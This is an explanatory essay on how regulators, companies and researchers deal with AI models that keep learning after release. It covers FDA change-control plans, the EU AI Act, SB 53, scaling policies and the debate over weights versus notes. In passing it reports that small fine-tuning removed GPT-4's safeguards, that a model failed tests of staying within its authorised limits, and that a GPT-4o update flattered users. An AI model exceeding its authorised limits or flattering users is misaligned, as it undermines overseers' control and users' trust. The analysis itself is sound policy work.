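The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, including software that helps diagnose or treat disease. In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) asked whether a regulator that has found an algorithm safe should authorise only the version it examined, or also let the algorithm learn and adapt.

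The FDA took up the same question that year in a discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. Until then, the agency had typically cleared only locked algorithms, which give the same result each time they receive the same input and don't change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes through a defined learning process, so the same scan may get a different result after an update. Most chat assistants aren't locked by the paper's definition, even though their weights are fixed, because the same question can get different answers.

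The maker of a locked device can still change it, but under the FDA's software rules it needs a new review if the change creates or alters a risk of significant harm, changes a safeguard against such harm, or significantly affects how well the device works for patients. The agency expected many cases of retraining on new data to meet these criteria. The median AI device cleared in 2025 waited 142 days for a decision, according to *2025 Year in Review* by the consultancy Innolitics. At that pace, if the five-hourly model needed a new review for each update, its developer would train about 680 newer versions before getting a decision on the first, and hospitals would in practice be using a frozen model.

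### Change control plans

A manufacturer can use a predetermined change control plan to ask the FDA to authorise certain future changes together with the device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* traces the legal basis to a law that Congress passed in December 2022. The FDA gave detailed advice in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and the current edition dates from 2025. The advice isn't binding, but manufacturers are still required to get authorisation.

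A plan has three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change, such as retraining to detect more tumours or accepting images from another make of scanner. It also states how often the changes will happen, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same ones.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with the pass mark set in advance.
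3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The FDA recommends that a manufacturer plan a small number of specific changes that it can test. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, so extending it from adults to children would probably need a new review. Changing the plan generally needs a new review too. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks having the device classed as adulterated and misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell across state lines.

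The agency calls changes that software makes automatically, without human review, "continuous learning." It will consider plans that include such changes, but regards them as more complex and suggests that manufacturers limit how far the updates can go. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning or for replacing the model freely.

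Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease, has had an update of this kind. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the updated version had to meet the same overall accuracy targets as the original. Its developers kept each patient's data in either the training set or the test set, not both, and checked that the updated version was no worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients. Testing against both the original targets and the previous version guards against the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues simulated.

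American law contains a similar protection. Many manufacturers get clearance by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, they must compare theirs with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. This prevents a series of small losses from lowering the standard for other products. But once the FDA clears a modified version in a later submission, that version can serve as the comparison, so the standard could still slip from one clearance to the next.

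The model retrained every five hours would struggle to qualify for a plan because it also learns from recruiters and programmers, so nobody could give the agency a short list of how it will change. The developer could instead keep a separate copy for hospitals and retrain it only on scans. Updates to that copy would then need no new review if they passed the agreed tests. Five hours would probably still be too short a cycle, because the developer needs confirmed cases to test each version and doctors may take weeks to confirm a diagnosis.

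Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports the results of *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026), a search of the FDA's databases. Of 794 AI devices the agency authorised between 2023 and 2025, 43 had a plan, or 5.4 per cent. Only 72 per cent of the published plans showed all three parts above and a plan for notifying users. Innolitics counted 30 plans among 295 devices cleared in 2025, or about 10 per cent, so use may be growing, though the two counts may not cover the same devices.

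The researchers call this a missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers. One possible explanation is that manufacturers seldom retrain their products. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) cites a finding by Wu and colleagues that only 2 per cent of FDA-approved AI devices reported an update with new data. Updates could also be rare because of the rules, since a manufacturer that expects a long review has a reason not to change its software.

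### Testing after approval

A plan controls the changes a manufacturer makes, but a device's accuracy can also change when its patients do. Vokinger and colleagues, in *Continual Learning in Medical Devices* (2021), argued for testing after approval as well as before it. A frozen device also needs this later testing, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating older patients.

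The FDA's existing reporting system is poorly suited to the task because it collects reports of individual incidents. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 943 incident reports on 823 AI devices, which judged the system insufficient for assessing their safety. If a program that used to miss five cancers in 100 gradually comes to miss eight, no single case shows the decline, and no one has to report it.

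Afdideh and colleagues built software to fill part of this gap. It compares each retrained version with a fixed reference and approves it, approves it with conditions, sends it to clinicians or rejects it. A separate alarm covers the version already in use. In a trial on predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the reference model caught 72.3 per cent of cases and a later version caught 70.2 per cent. The later version would have passed a rule with only the absolute minimum of 66 per cent, but the software sent it for review because it had fallen by more than the 1.5 points allowed.

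They also tested whether the software could detect data from a different hospital. With groups of 500 or more patients, it detected every change and raised no false alarms on patients from the original hospital, but it missed some changes with smaller groups. A hospital scanning 100 patients a day would need five days to collect 500, and the model that updates every five hours would go through 24 versions in that time.

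These results are a proof of concept. The researchers engineered most of the sepsis scenarios to produce particular decisions, and chose the thresholds for illustration. The alarm for changing data detects only a change in the patients' measurements, so it would miss a change in what those measurements mean, for example if a new treatment altered the early signs of sepsis.

### The European Union

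European law on medical devices has no explicit procedure for approving or monitoring an algorithm that continues to learn after release, according to *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*. A significant change to the algorithm requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the legal requirements. Manufacturers may respond by locking their models.

The EU AI Act adds rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including many medical devices and software for ranking job applicants. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose.

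Article 43(4) also makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation do not count as substantial. The exception resembles the American plan but comes with much less guidance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail the provider must give about the permitted changes. Afdideh and colleagues add that no EU instrument yet sets up an equivalent of the FDA's procedure.

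Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later receives. For example, if the five-hourly model ranks job applicants, an employer hires the ones ranked highest, and the model learns from how they perform, it gets no data on how the rejected applicants would have done and can't correct its mistakes about them. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible. The rule doesn't directly address a coding assistant that learns to please its users, which isn't normally a high-risk system.

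None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

After December 2027, the hiring software's routine updates, made every five hours, would not trigger a new assessment if the developer had described such updates in its original documents. An update outside that description would trigger one only if it affected compliance or changed the software's purpose. The Act leaves unclear whether updates should be judged individually or together. Fifty updates might each make the rankings slightly less accurate without affecting compliance, even though their combined effect does affect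 it. Providers of hiring software generally carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so a new assessment need not involve an outside tester.

### General-purpose models in Europe

The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chat assistants, and these duties have applied since August 2, 2025. Providers must document their models and publish a summary of the training material. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate the model and reduce the risks. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026.

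These duties apply whether or not a model is substantially modified. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after its main training run, before or after release, as part of the same model's life. The model updated every five hours would therefore remain one model however much its weights changed. Its developer would not have to start again with each update, but would have to keep assessing the risks for as long as the model was available.

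The guidelines do not require a full evaluation of every version. A voluntary code of practice goes further, committing its signatories to update their risk report when a change has materially undermined the original justification for release. For their most capable models, they must generally update the report at least every six months. A model updated every five hours would go through about 880 versions in that time.

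Someone other than the original provider who modifies a model can become its provider, with duties limited to the modification. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that would be more than 3 × 10^24. A company that trained a small adapter for its own staff would use far less, so it would normally take on no duties as a provider, even if the adapter weakened the model's refusals. Computing power is a poor guide to how much a modification matters, because harmful fine-tuning can require very little of it. For example, fine-tuning on 340 examples removed GPT-4's safeguards.

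### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and requires their developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. The law does not require a regulator's approval before release.

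SB 53 does not define a substantial modification, but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a model has changed enough to need a new report. Whether the model updated every five hours needs one would therefore depend largely on its developer's own criteria, and a typical update would almost certainly not meet them. A careful developer could limit the total change since the last report, but another could compare each version only with the one before it.

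SB 53's computing threshold does cover repeated learning, because it counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. Suppose a model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and each update adds 10^22. After 1,000 updates, or about 208 days, the total would reach 10^26, and the next update would bring the model under the law even though no single change had been large.

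New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach closely, so it will probably treat updates made every five hours much as California does. Its effect on models that keep learning may depend on how the state's regulator interprets a developer's criteria.

### When the companies retest

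The largest AI companies also have their own policies on when to reassess a model for severe risks. The table gives the triggers in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and in the equivalent documents from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The latest major rewrite of Anthropic's policy also dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate.

| Policy | What prompts a new assessment | Effect on the five-hourly model |
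|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | A risk report every three to six months, and further analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model than the last report covered | None for a typical update; about 440 to 880 versions between reports |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | A major new model, a smaller update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability, or a change in how it offers a model that makes earlier reports out of date | New assessment only if an update brought a large gain |
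| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | The first outside release of a new model, and later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance | New assessment only if a version brought a clear gain |

These triggers work only if the developer already runs quick tests on every version, because only testing can show whether a model's capabilities have jumped. Small gains can also add up without any version looking materially better than the one before. Anthropic's policy handles this case better because the company compares a new release with the models in its last report, and the reports follow a set schedule.

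Earlier policies had firmer triggers for testing. Anthropic's 2024 version called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts better training methods, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's first version, also from 2024, aimed to test after a sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning progress. A model that learned continuously would eventually have reached these thresholds even if its test scores hardly changed.

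The current triggers also mainly concern what a model can do. If users' complaints weakened the coding version's refusals, its abilities might not change. A broader trigger would help only if the assessment that followed measured the right behaviour, which OpenAI's review of the flattering GPT-4o update did not.

### Wilf-Townsend's argument

In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, an essay for the legal website Lawfare, Georgetown University law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that much AI regulation assumes a finished product and would fit badly with models that learn from their users. He acknowledges that predictions about such learning are speculative and that it may turn out to be harmless.

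He starts with laws that select models by the computing power used in training, as SB 53 and parts of the EU AI Act do. If a model gained abilities from its users, the computing power used before release would be a worse guide to how dangerous it was. If each user's copy learned separately, there would be at least as many models as users, and he thinks this could end regulation aimed at particular models. An audit would miss anything a model learned afterwards, such as information about biological weapons picked up while working at a pharmaceutical company.

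He also asks who should pay when something goes wrong. In his example, a developer takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent who uses it for some time unintentionally teaches it to discriminate against clients. The agent caused the change but probably didn't know how to prevent it, and the developer, which had the expertise, didn't cause it.

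At present, the companies that understand the models best also control what the models can do, which makes those companies an obvious target for regulation. If models learned in use, some of that control would pass to people with much less expertise. Wilf-Townsend thinks this would also weaken laws that regulate AI companies' general practices, an approach that has gained support as the limits of regulating individual models have become clearer. A company could follow good practices throughout development and still lose control of what its model later became.

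His argument applies most strongly to models that learn separately for each customer, especially on the customer's own computers. The developer of the five-hourly model chooses the training data, tests each version and decides whether to release it, so the company in control also has the expertise. Cursor's autocomplete model, which he mentions as an example of frequent updating, works this way. The insurance example is also less puzzling if the developer hosts every customer's copy. The developer designed the learning process and could look for the same bad habit across thousands of copies, which no insurance agent could do.

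Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators might monitor individual copies continuously, pay more attention to users and companies that adapt models, or regulate how developers allow their models to change. Monitoring each copy could expose users' private information, and making users liable might put them off the technology. The FDA already does a version of the last option when it authorises a change control plan, which approves a process of change instead of a single fixed product.

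However, the precedent comes from devices with a defined medical purpose, and the agency asks for a short list of changes that the manufacturer can test. A hospital copy that learned only from lung scans could meet that standard. The developer of a general assistant that learned from whatever its users did could probably specify the behaviour that must not change, such as refusing to write malware, but not everything the assistant might learn.

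## Whether competition will push developers to give up fixed weights

Outside medicine and a few other regulated uses, the law leaves developers largely free to sell an assistant that keeps learning from its users. Some writers on AI expect them to do so, because customers would pay more for it and no company would want to leave the market to a rival. The prediction combines four claims:

1. An assistant that learns on the job is worth much more than one that doesn't.
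2. Stored notes and long conversations can't supply most of that value, so the weights have to change.
3. Some company, or a developer that publishes its weights, will release such a system, and others will have to follow.
4. When commercial pressure conflicts with safety assurance, developers will give up the assurance.

These claims may hold for some products and fail for others.

### What learning on the job is worth

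Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, made the best-known case for the first claim in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He wrote that he had spent more than a hundred hours trying to make language models useful in producing his show. They could tidy transcripts and pick out clips to a mediocre standard, but he had no way to teach them to do it better, whereas his human editors had improved by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked. He compared prompting a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom gets one attempt before the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next.

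Patel estimated that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would have disappeared. He expected models to become much more valuable once they could learn continually, because copies doing different jobs could pool what they learned. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

In a second essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel described a dinner with an AI researcher and a biologist whose work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. The researcher replied that training a model to classify images is routine. Patel argued that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that building a separate training programme for every such task would not be worthwhile, whereas a new employee learns the task without one.

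Senior people at the AI companies have mostly agreed that the problem matters, but not on how hard it is. According to Transformer's January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and runs Safe Superintelligence, shared Patel's view. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, thought the field was three to five big papers away from a solution. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seems. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Weight-based learning was still mostly at the research stage in late 2026, so Douglas's forecast looks premature unless memory features count as a solution.

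Start-ups are selling the same idea. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Jessy Lin, a founder of Engram, says models are now limited less by intelligence than by their grasp of new and changing situations. Engram wants to train that knowledge into the weights. Founder Park's *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* (2026), a Chinese article, describes Mind Lab, a team that has entered the field with its own model and wants to make training a model as simple as using one. Founders have an interest in promoting this account, and some plan to meet the demand without changing the main model. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) describes software that learns how an organisation works and uses that knowledge to improve prompts before they reach another company's model.

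Tech.eu also cites a 2026 McKinsey survey of 1,719 executives, in which 80 per cent said AI had made them more productive but only 37 per cent said it had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings. One explanation is that models never learn the unwritten knowledge held by a few experienced staff. Another is that large firms adopt new technology slowly. Patel rejects the second, citing an argument by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes that skilled immigrants fit into an economy quickly, so software with the same abilities would too. The survey results don't show which explanation is right.

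Sales of frozen models are evidence against the strongest version of Patel's claim. In December 2025 he put AI companies' revenue about four orders of magnitude below the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn each year. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion, that is about 1/460 of their earnings, a gap of less than three orders of magnitude, and it comes from a single company whose models don't change their weights in use.

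In a reply published with the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) essay, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research also suggested that something other than learning, such as poor judgement over long pieces of work, held models back on most useful tasks. For Patel's own podcast tasks, he thought that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough, but that nobody had made it an easy-to-use feature. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted by Transformer, expects that larger systems will, without any special method, eventually appear to learn as people do.

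Knowledge of a particular workplace is valuable, and most of it is missing from the pretraining text. The first claim therefore seems right for jobs that depend on such knowledge, but exaggerated for jobs that a capable model with good instructions can already mostly do. It doesn't follow that the knowledge has to be in the weights.

### Whether notes can replace new weights

HunterJay, who writes on the forum LessWrong, makes the case for notes in *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026). He proposes that a model finish each task by writing a few short memories and some detailed documentation. The memories, such as the fact that a company prefers to communicate in German, always stay in the model's context window, and the model can look up the documentation when needed.

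He works through an example to show how much room there is. A model has a context window of a million tokens and uses up to 500,000 for a task, which leaves 500,000 for memories. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each, it fills the space in

500,000 ÷ (10 × 1,000) = 50 days.

He supposes that by then the developer has released a better model, which inherits the notes and compresses them. If the memories mostly point to documents stored elsewhere and take only 1,000 tokens a day, the space lasts 500 days. He acknowledges that the numbers are invented, and he hasn't run an experiment.

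HunterJay thinks memory features disappointed at first because writing a good note is hard. The model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy wouldn't, and predict how that copy will read the note. He suggests training for this directly. A model would do a task and write notes, and fresh copies would use the notes on other tasks, some similar and some unrelated. The reward would depend on how well all the copies did, with a penalty for long notes. This training would happen before release, so the released weights could stay fixed.

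Context windows have also been growing, by 30 times a year according to *The huge potential implications of long context inference* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. At a tenth of that rate, the million-token window in HunterJay's example would reach three million tokens after a year and hold 250 days of memories at the faster rate of note-taking. Epoch AI adds that very long contexts may be too slow or expensive without better hardware and algorithms. *When Refusals Fail* also found that agents work much worse with very long contexts, so a larger window doesn't guarantee a proportionate gain.

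Patel found another weakness while programming with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It periodically summarises a long session to save space, and afterwards it would often undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it. He expects the problem to be worse outside software, where more of the skill is hard to put into words.

Byrnes thinks notes have a more basic limit. In the discussion under his post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he imagines a language model trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model could not solve tricky problems that went beyond the books.

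Byrnes argues from how a model reads. It produces each token in one pass through its layers, and each layer can build only on the layers before it. A reader can't understand eigenvectors without understanding matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without understanding matrices. He believes that understanding linear algebra from nothing takes more of these dependent steps than one pass allows. The model can write notes as it goes, but its weights are the same on the next pass, so it understands the notes no better than the textbooks. A student's brain changes as she studies the same books, and after a few weeks she understands them.

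One commenter disagreed about the notes, arguing that a model could use one pass to work out a simpler explanation and write it down. On later passes, its early layers could process that explanation quickly, leaving the other layers free to take the reasoning further. Training could reward the model for writing explanations suited to how it processes text. Byrnes replied that the notes are no different from extra textbook pages, and that no text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that had not been trained on linear algebra, but nobody has run the experiment.

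The closest published evidence is the language test in Google's sleep research, where moving new knowledge into the weights worked much better than in-context learning. This result supports Byrnes's view for material far from anything in a model's training. But *Learning on the Job* found that agents with frozen weights and saved lessons improved with practice on ordinary tasks.

Much of the disagreement between Byrnes and HunterJay arises because they have different kinds of work in mind. Byrnes is mainly concerned with inventing new fields and then building further fields on them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* quotes his belief that language models can't do this. If he is wrong, his next claim would be that it requires changing the weights. HunterJay is concerned with a model that answers a company's phones or works on its software, where the new facts mostly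 fit concepts the model already has. For example, CodeBot doesn't need new concepts to remember that a library has renamed a function.

Amodei leans towards HunterJay's side. He told Patel that whether AI needs to learn as people do is an interesting puzzle but probably doesn't matter, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field now largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context. The second claim is therefore doubtful for everyday assistants and more plausible for scientific research, which is a much smaller market.

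### Who would release first

The June 2026 post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* says AI companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public a system whose updates are both unlimited and unreadable, especially if readable notes can handle most white-collar work. But it warns that open-source developers would do so once the methods are common. If the resulting systems were much more capable than the restricted ones, companies that had planned to keep their limits might drop them.

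An early sign of what open developers could do came in November 2026. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues gave a freely downloadable model access to its own 27 billion weights, 3,000 practice mathematics problems and a place to run programs. They switched off the usual training tools, so the model had to edit its weights directly. It could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. In eight sessions it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent.

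The work ran on one graphics chip in a few hours, which puts it within reach of hobbyists. The model was still far from learning on the job. Each session started from the original weights, so gains didn't accumulate, and three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves. Nobody outside the team had replicated the results when The Rio Times reported them. The researchers want a person to approve every model produced this way, but they can't require that of anyone who has downloaded the weights.

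One developer giving up fixed weights doesn't by itself force others to follow. Cursor has trained its coding model on customers' work since at least March 2026, but its published improvements of a few per cent gave rivals little reason to copy it. To push rivals to follow, a developer would need a visible advantage, such as an assistant that clearly outperformed a frozen model with good notes after both had spent a month in the same office.

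Patel expects any such advantage to be temporary. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he predicted that companies would first release a partial version, and that rivals would learn how it worked by using it and soon reproduce it. Earlier advantages that people expected to compound, such as a large base of chat users, had done little to reduce competition. He also expects each additional deployed copy to add less. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, but the millionth would rarely see anything the others had missed.

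This makes an uncontrolled race less likely, because a company that waits six months to test its own version doesn't lose the market for good. It also means a popular feature would spread quickly. One reply to Patel is that learning may arrive by degrees, as it does in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. In the scenario, developers add a further round of fine-tuning every week and eventually every day, using more and more data from real work, and no company announces that it has given up fixed weights.

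### Whether safety would give way

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards is the clearest evidence for the fourth claim. According to a Semafor report that month, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes a safety measure depend on rivals' progress, as we would expect if the competition argument is right.

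OpenAI's decision in September 2026 is evidence on the other side, because the company gave up a launch despite intense competition. It shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

Neither decision was about learning in use, and each shows only part of how a company weighs safety against competition. Anthropic dropped a promise about future circumstances, which lost it no sales. OpenAI gave up a product, but it had begun selling the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, earlier the same month, so its customers still had a recent model to buy. A harder test would be whether a developer would hold back an unsafe learning feature when its rivals already sold one.

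The OpenAI case also depended on fixed weights. The testers examined a finished model, found a problem and could stop its release. If the model already on sale had developed the same fault by learning from customers, the company would have had to notice the change and withdraw a product that people relied on, as it did with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

Lambert worries about a different commercial motive, the wish to hold people's attention. Social media feeds already adjust to each user in real time, and he fears chatbots would do the same if companies could update their models directly from each user's reactions. He would rather the public not have such models under companies' current incentives. An assistant that adapted to keep people talking could be very profitable without being more useful for their work, so this pressure would remain even if notes proved good enough for work.

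In February 2026 Amodei suggested that one way to make AI systems safe might be not to let them learn continually. He also suggested that an international agreement to avoid a particular technical path was at least conceivable, though he remained sceptical. Such an agreement would remove the fear of being undercut, which is the main reason to expect the fourth claim to hold. But compliance would be hard to check, because a company can change a model's weights without outsiders noticing.

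### The cost of separate weights

The cheapest way to serve a language model is to handle many requests at once. To produce each token, the computer has to read the model's weights from memory, and one reading can serve the whole batch. Knoche points out in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* that this saving disappears if each user has different weights.

As a simplified example, suppose that CodeBot's weights take up 100 gigabytes and that a server can read them all 100 times a second. Each reading produces one token for every request in a batch, so a batch of 50 requests yields 100 × 50 = 5,000 tokens a second. If the 50 requests come from customers with 50 different sets of weights, each reading serves only one request. Output falls to 100 tokens a second, and each token needs 50 times as much hardware. Real servers have other bottlenecks, so the difference may be smaller.

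Small adapters avoid most of this overhead. If the model is 100 gigabytes and each customer's adapter is a thousandth of that size, 50 adapters add 5 gigabytes to what the server reads for everybody. Adapters are also becoming easier to produce. A commenter on Byrnes's post describes a method, published by the company Sakana AI in February 2026, in which one network writes an adapter for another almost instantly, without the usual training run. Adapters can't hold everything, though. Transformer compares them to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can adjust the recipes but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

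Knoche therefore expects weight-based learning to appear first where a developer can compute one update and share it among many users, as Cursor does. He sees large businesses as the most interesting later market. A company might pay for a model that keeps training on its code, internal documents and public staff messages, and that eventually holds more information about the business than any single employee does.

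A private copy of a model can be worth its cost to a big firm. If the copy needed eight rented chips at $3 an hour each, it would cost 8 × $3 × 8,760 hours, or about $210,000 a year. Knoche puts the cost of one senior engineer at more than $200,000. A firm with 200 such engineers would recover the expense if the private copy made them about half a per cent more productive than the shared model did, before counting the cost of training and testing it. The 200 engineers would also send enough requests to fill batches of their own. A firm with two engineers could not recover the expense or fill the batches.

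O'Neill and Partridge (2026) of Baseten, a company that hosts models for other businesses, argue in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* that continual learning has greater downsides the more general a model is, so it favours specialised models. Baseten would gain if customers moved from a few general models to many specialised ones, but the argument is consistent with the evidence on forgetting, since a model with fewer skills has less to lose when it learns something new.

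### Stable versions and blame

Business customers also have reasons to prefer a model that doesn't change. A company that has built software around a model tests its prompts against a particular version, and would have to keep retesting them if the model's behavior kept changing. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell dated snapshots to meet this need.

Learned weights also tie a customer to an ageing model. HunterJay asks what would happen to a personal copy when the developer released a better model. The adapter or private weights would be specific to the old model, so the customer would have to train the new one from scratch or keep using the old one. Text files can move to the new model the same day. With releases every two months or so, that is a serious advantage, and it may be part of the reason customers have made do with notes.

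OpenAI is winding down its self-serve fine-tuning, which is consistent with weak demand from customers for their own weights. If OpenAI expected private models to become a major product, it would have had a reason to keep the service running. But the closure is weak evidence, because OpenAI may want to offer something better.

Developers would also face Wilf-Townsend's question of who should pay when a model learns something harmful. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a model with several learning systems running in parallel can become very hard to control, because nobody knows which one made a mistake. A developer that couldn't trace a fault might have to pay for it, or charge enough to cover the risk. Companies with well-known consumer products have more to lose from a public failure than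 start-ups do, which is another reason to expect small firms to experiment first.

These obstacles slow the shift more than they prevent it, because hardware gets cheaper and contracts can divide responsibility. They matter least to people who download open models and run a single copy on their own machine, since these people have no other customers' requests to batch with theirs and no one else to hold responsible.

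### Four possible outcomes

Developers could respond to these pressures in four main ways, and more than one could happen at once. For example, a company might sell frozen models to the public while internally using one that keeps learning.

| Outcome | Do tests before release still describe the product? | What would appear early |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent tested snapshots | Yes, if testing keeps pace | Gaps of weeks between versions; one safety report covering several of them; better notes that carry over |
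| Bounded updates for each customer | For the shared model, but only partly for the customer's version | Prices for hosted private models; contracts that limit drift and promise a way back |
| Unbounded learners inside companies | They cover the public snapshots but not the internal system | Internal models well ahead of public ones; access for a few research partners |
| Open release | Only for the weights as first published | Models published with code for updating them in use; owners' copies that behave differently; rivals loosening their limits |

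Frequent snapshots are the smallest change from current practice. The gaps between OpenAI's numbered versions have already shortened. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, according to its system card, 182 days after the GPT-5 snapshot of August 7, 2025, or about 61 days for each numbered step. METR published a measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, so the next three steps took at most 145 days, or about 48 each.

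The gap between releases then widened. GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers on September 3, according to the news agency AFP, at least 65 days after GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI shelved the version planned for October. Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22. That was 60 days after the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, published its results for Opus 5. Version numbers are a crude measure because some steps are much bigger than others, but neither company was close to releasing a new flagship every week.

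If the gaps between versions shrank, developers would be tempted to shorten their tests. With 48 days between versions, a 14-day assessment takes up less than a third of the time. With seven days between them, the developer would always have two versions in assessment, and each would reach customers two weeks after it was finished. HunterJay notes that if the interval shrank to a day or an hour, this would in practice be the same as continual learning. For general assistants, developers are more likely to give up fixed weights gradually, by shortening the interval, than through a single decision.

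Bounded updates for each customer would suit the large firms for which they make financial sense. The provider would train an adapter on the firm's work and agree to limits on how far it drifts. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that developers might also give such models a small amount of character training, which reinforces their intended values, before each daily release. Developers could also use an algorithm that withholds an update until a monitor has approved the output it would learn from. According to the post, this probably wouldn't reduce capability much, though nobody has tried it at scale.

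If Byrnes is right about the need for new weights but wrong about the limits of language models, companies would have unbounded learners internally. The post describes a scenario in which companies keep such systems mostly for themselves, give trusted partners access for work such as cancer research, and regularly release tested snapshots to everyone else. This assumes that open-source rivals don't force companies to do otherwise and that regulators don't object to a large gap between internal and public models. The public would get products with fixed weights, but the most capable and least predictable system would be inside the company, and METR has argued that a model can be dangerous before release.

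A company that keeps its own weights fixed cannot stop someone else from openly releasing a model that learns. Anyone with published weights can already retrain them, so the effect of such a release would depend on how well its learning method works. As long as frozen models with notes work as well, an open model that learns would attract enthusiasts and researchers but give the big companies little reason to change. If it began to win business customers from them, then going by Patel's account of how quickly rivals copy each other, they would probably have months rather than years to decide whether to match it.
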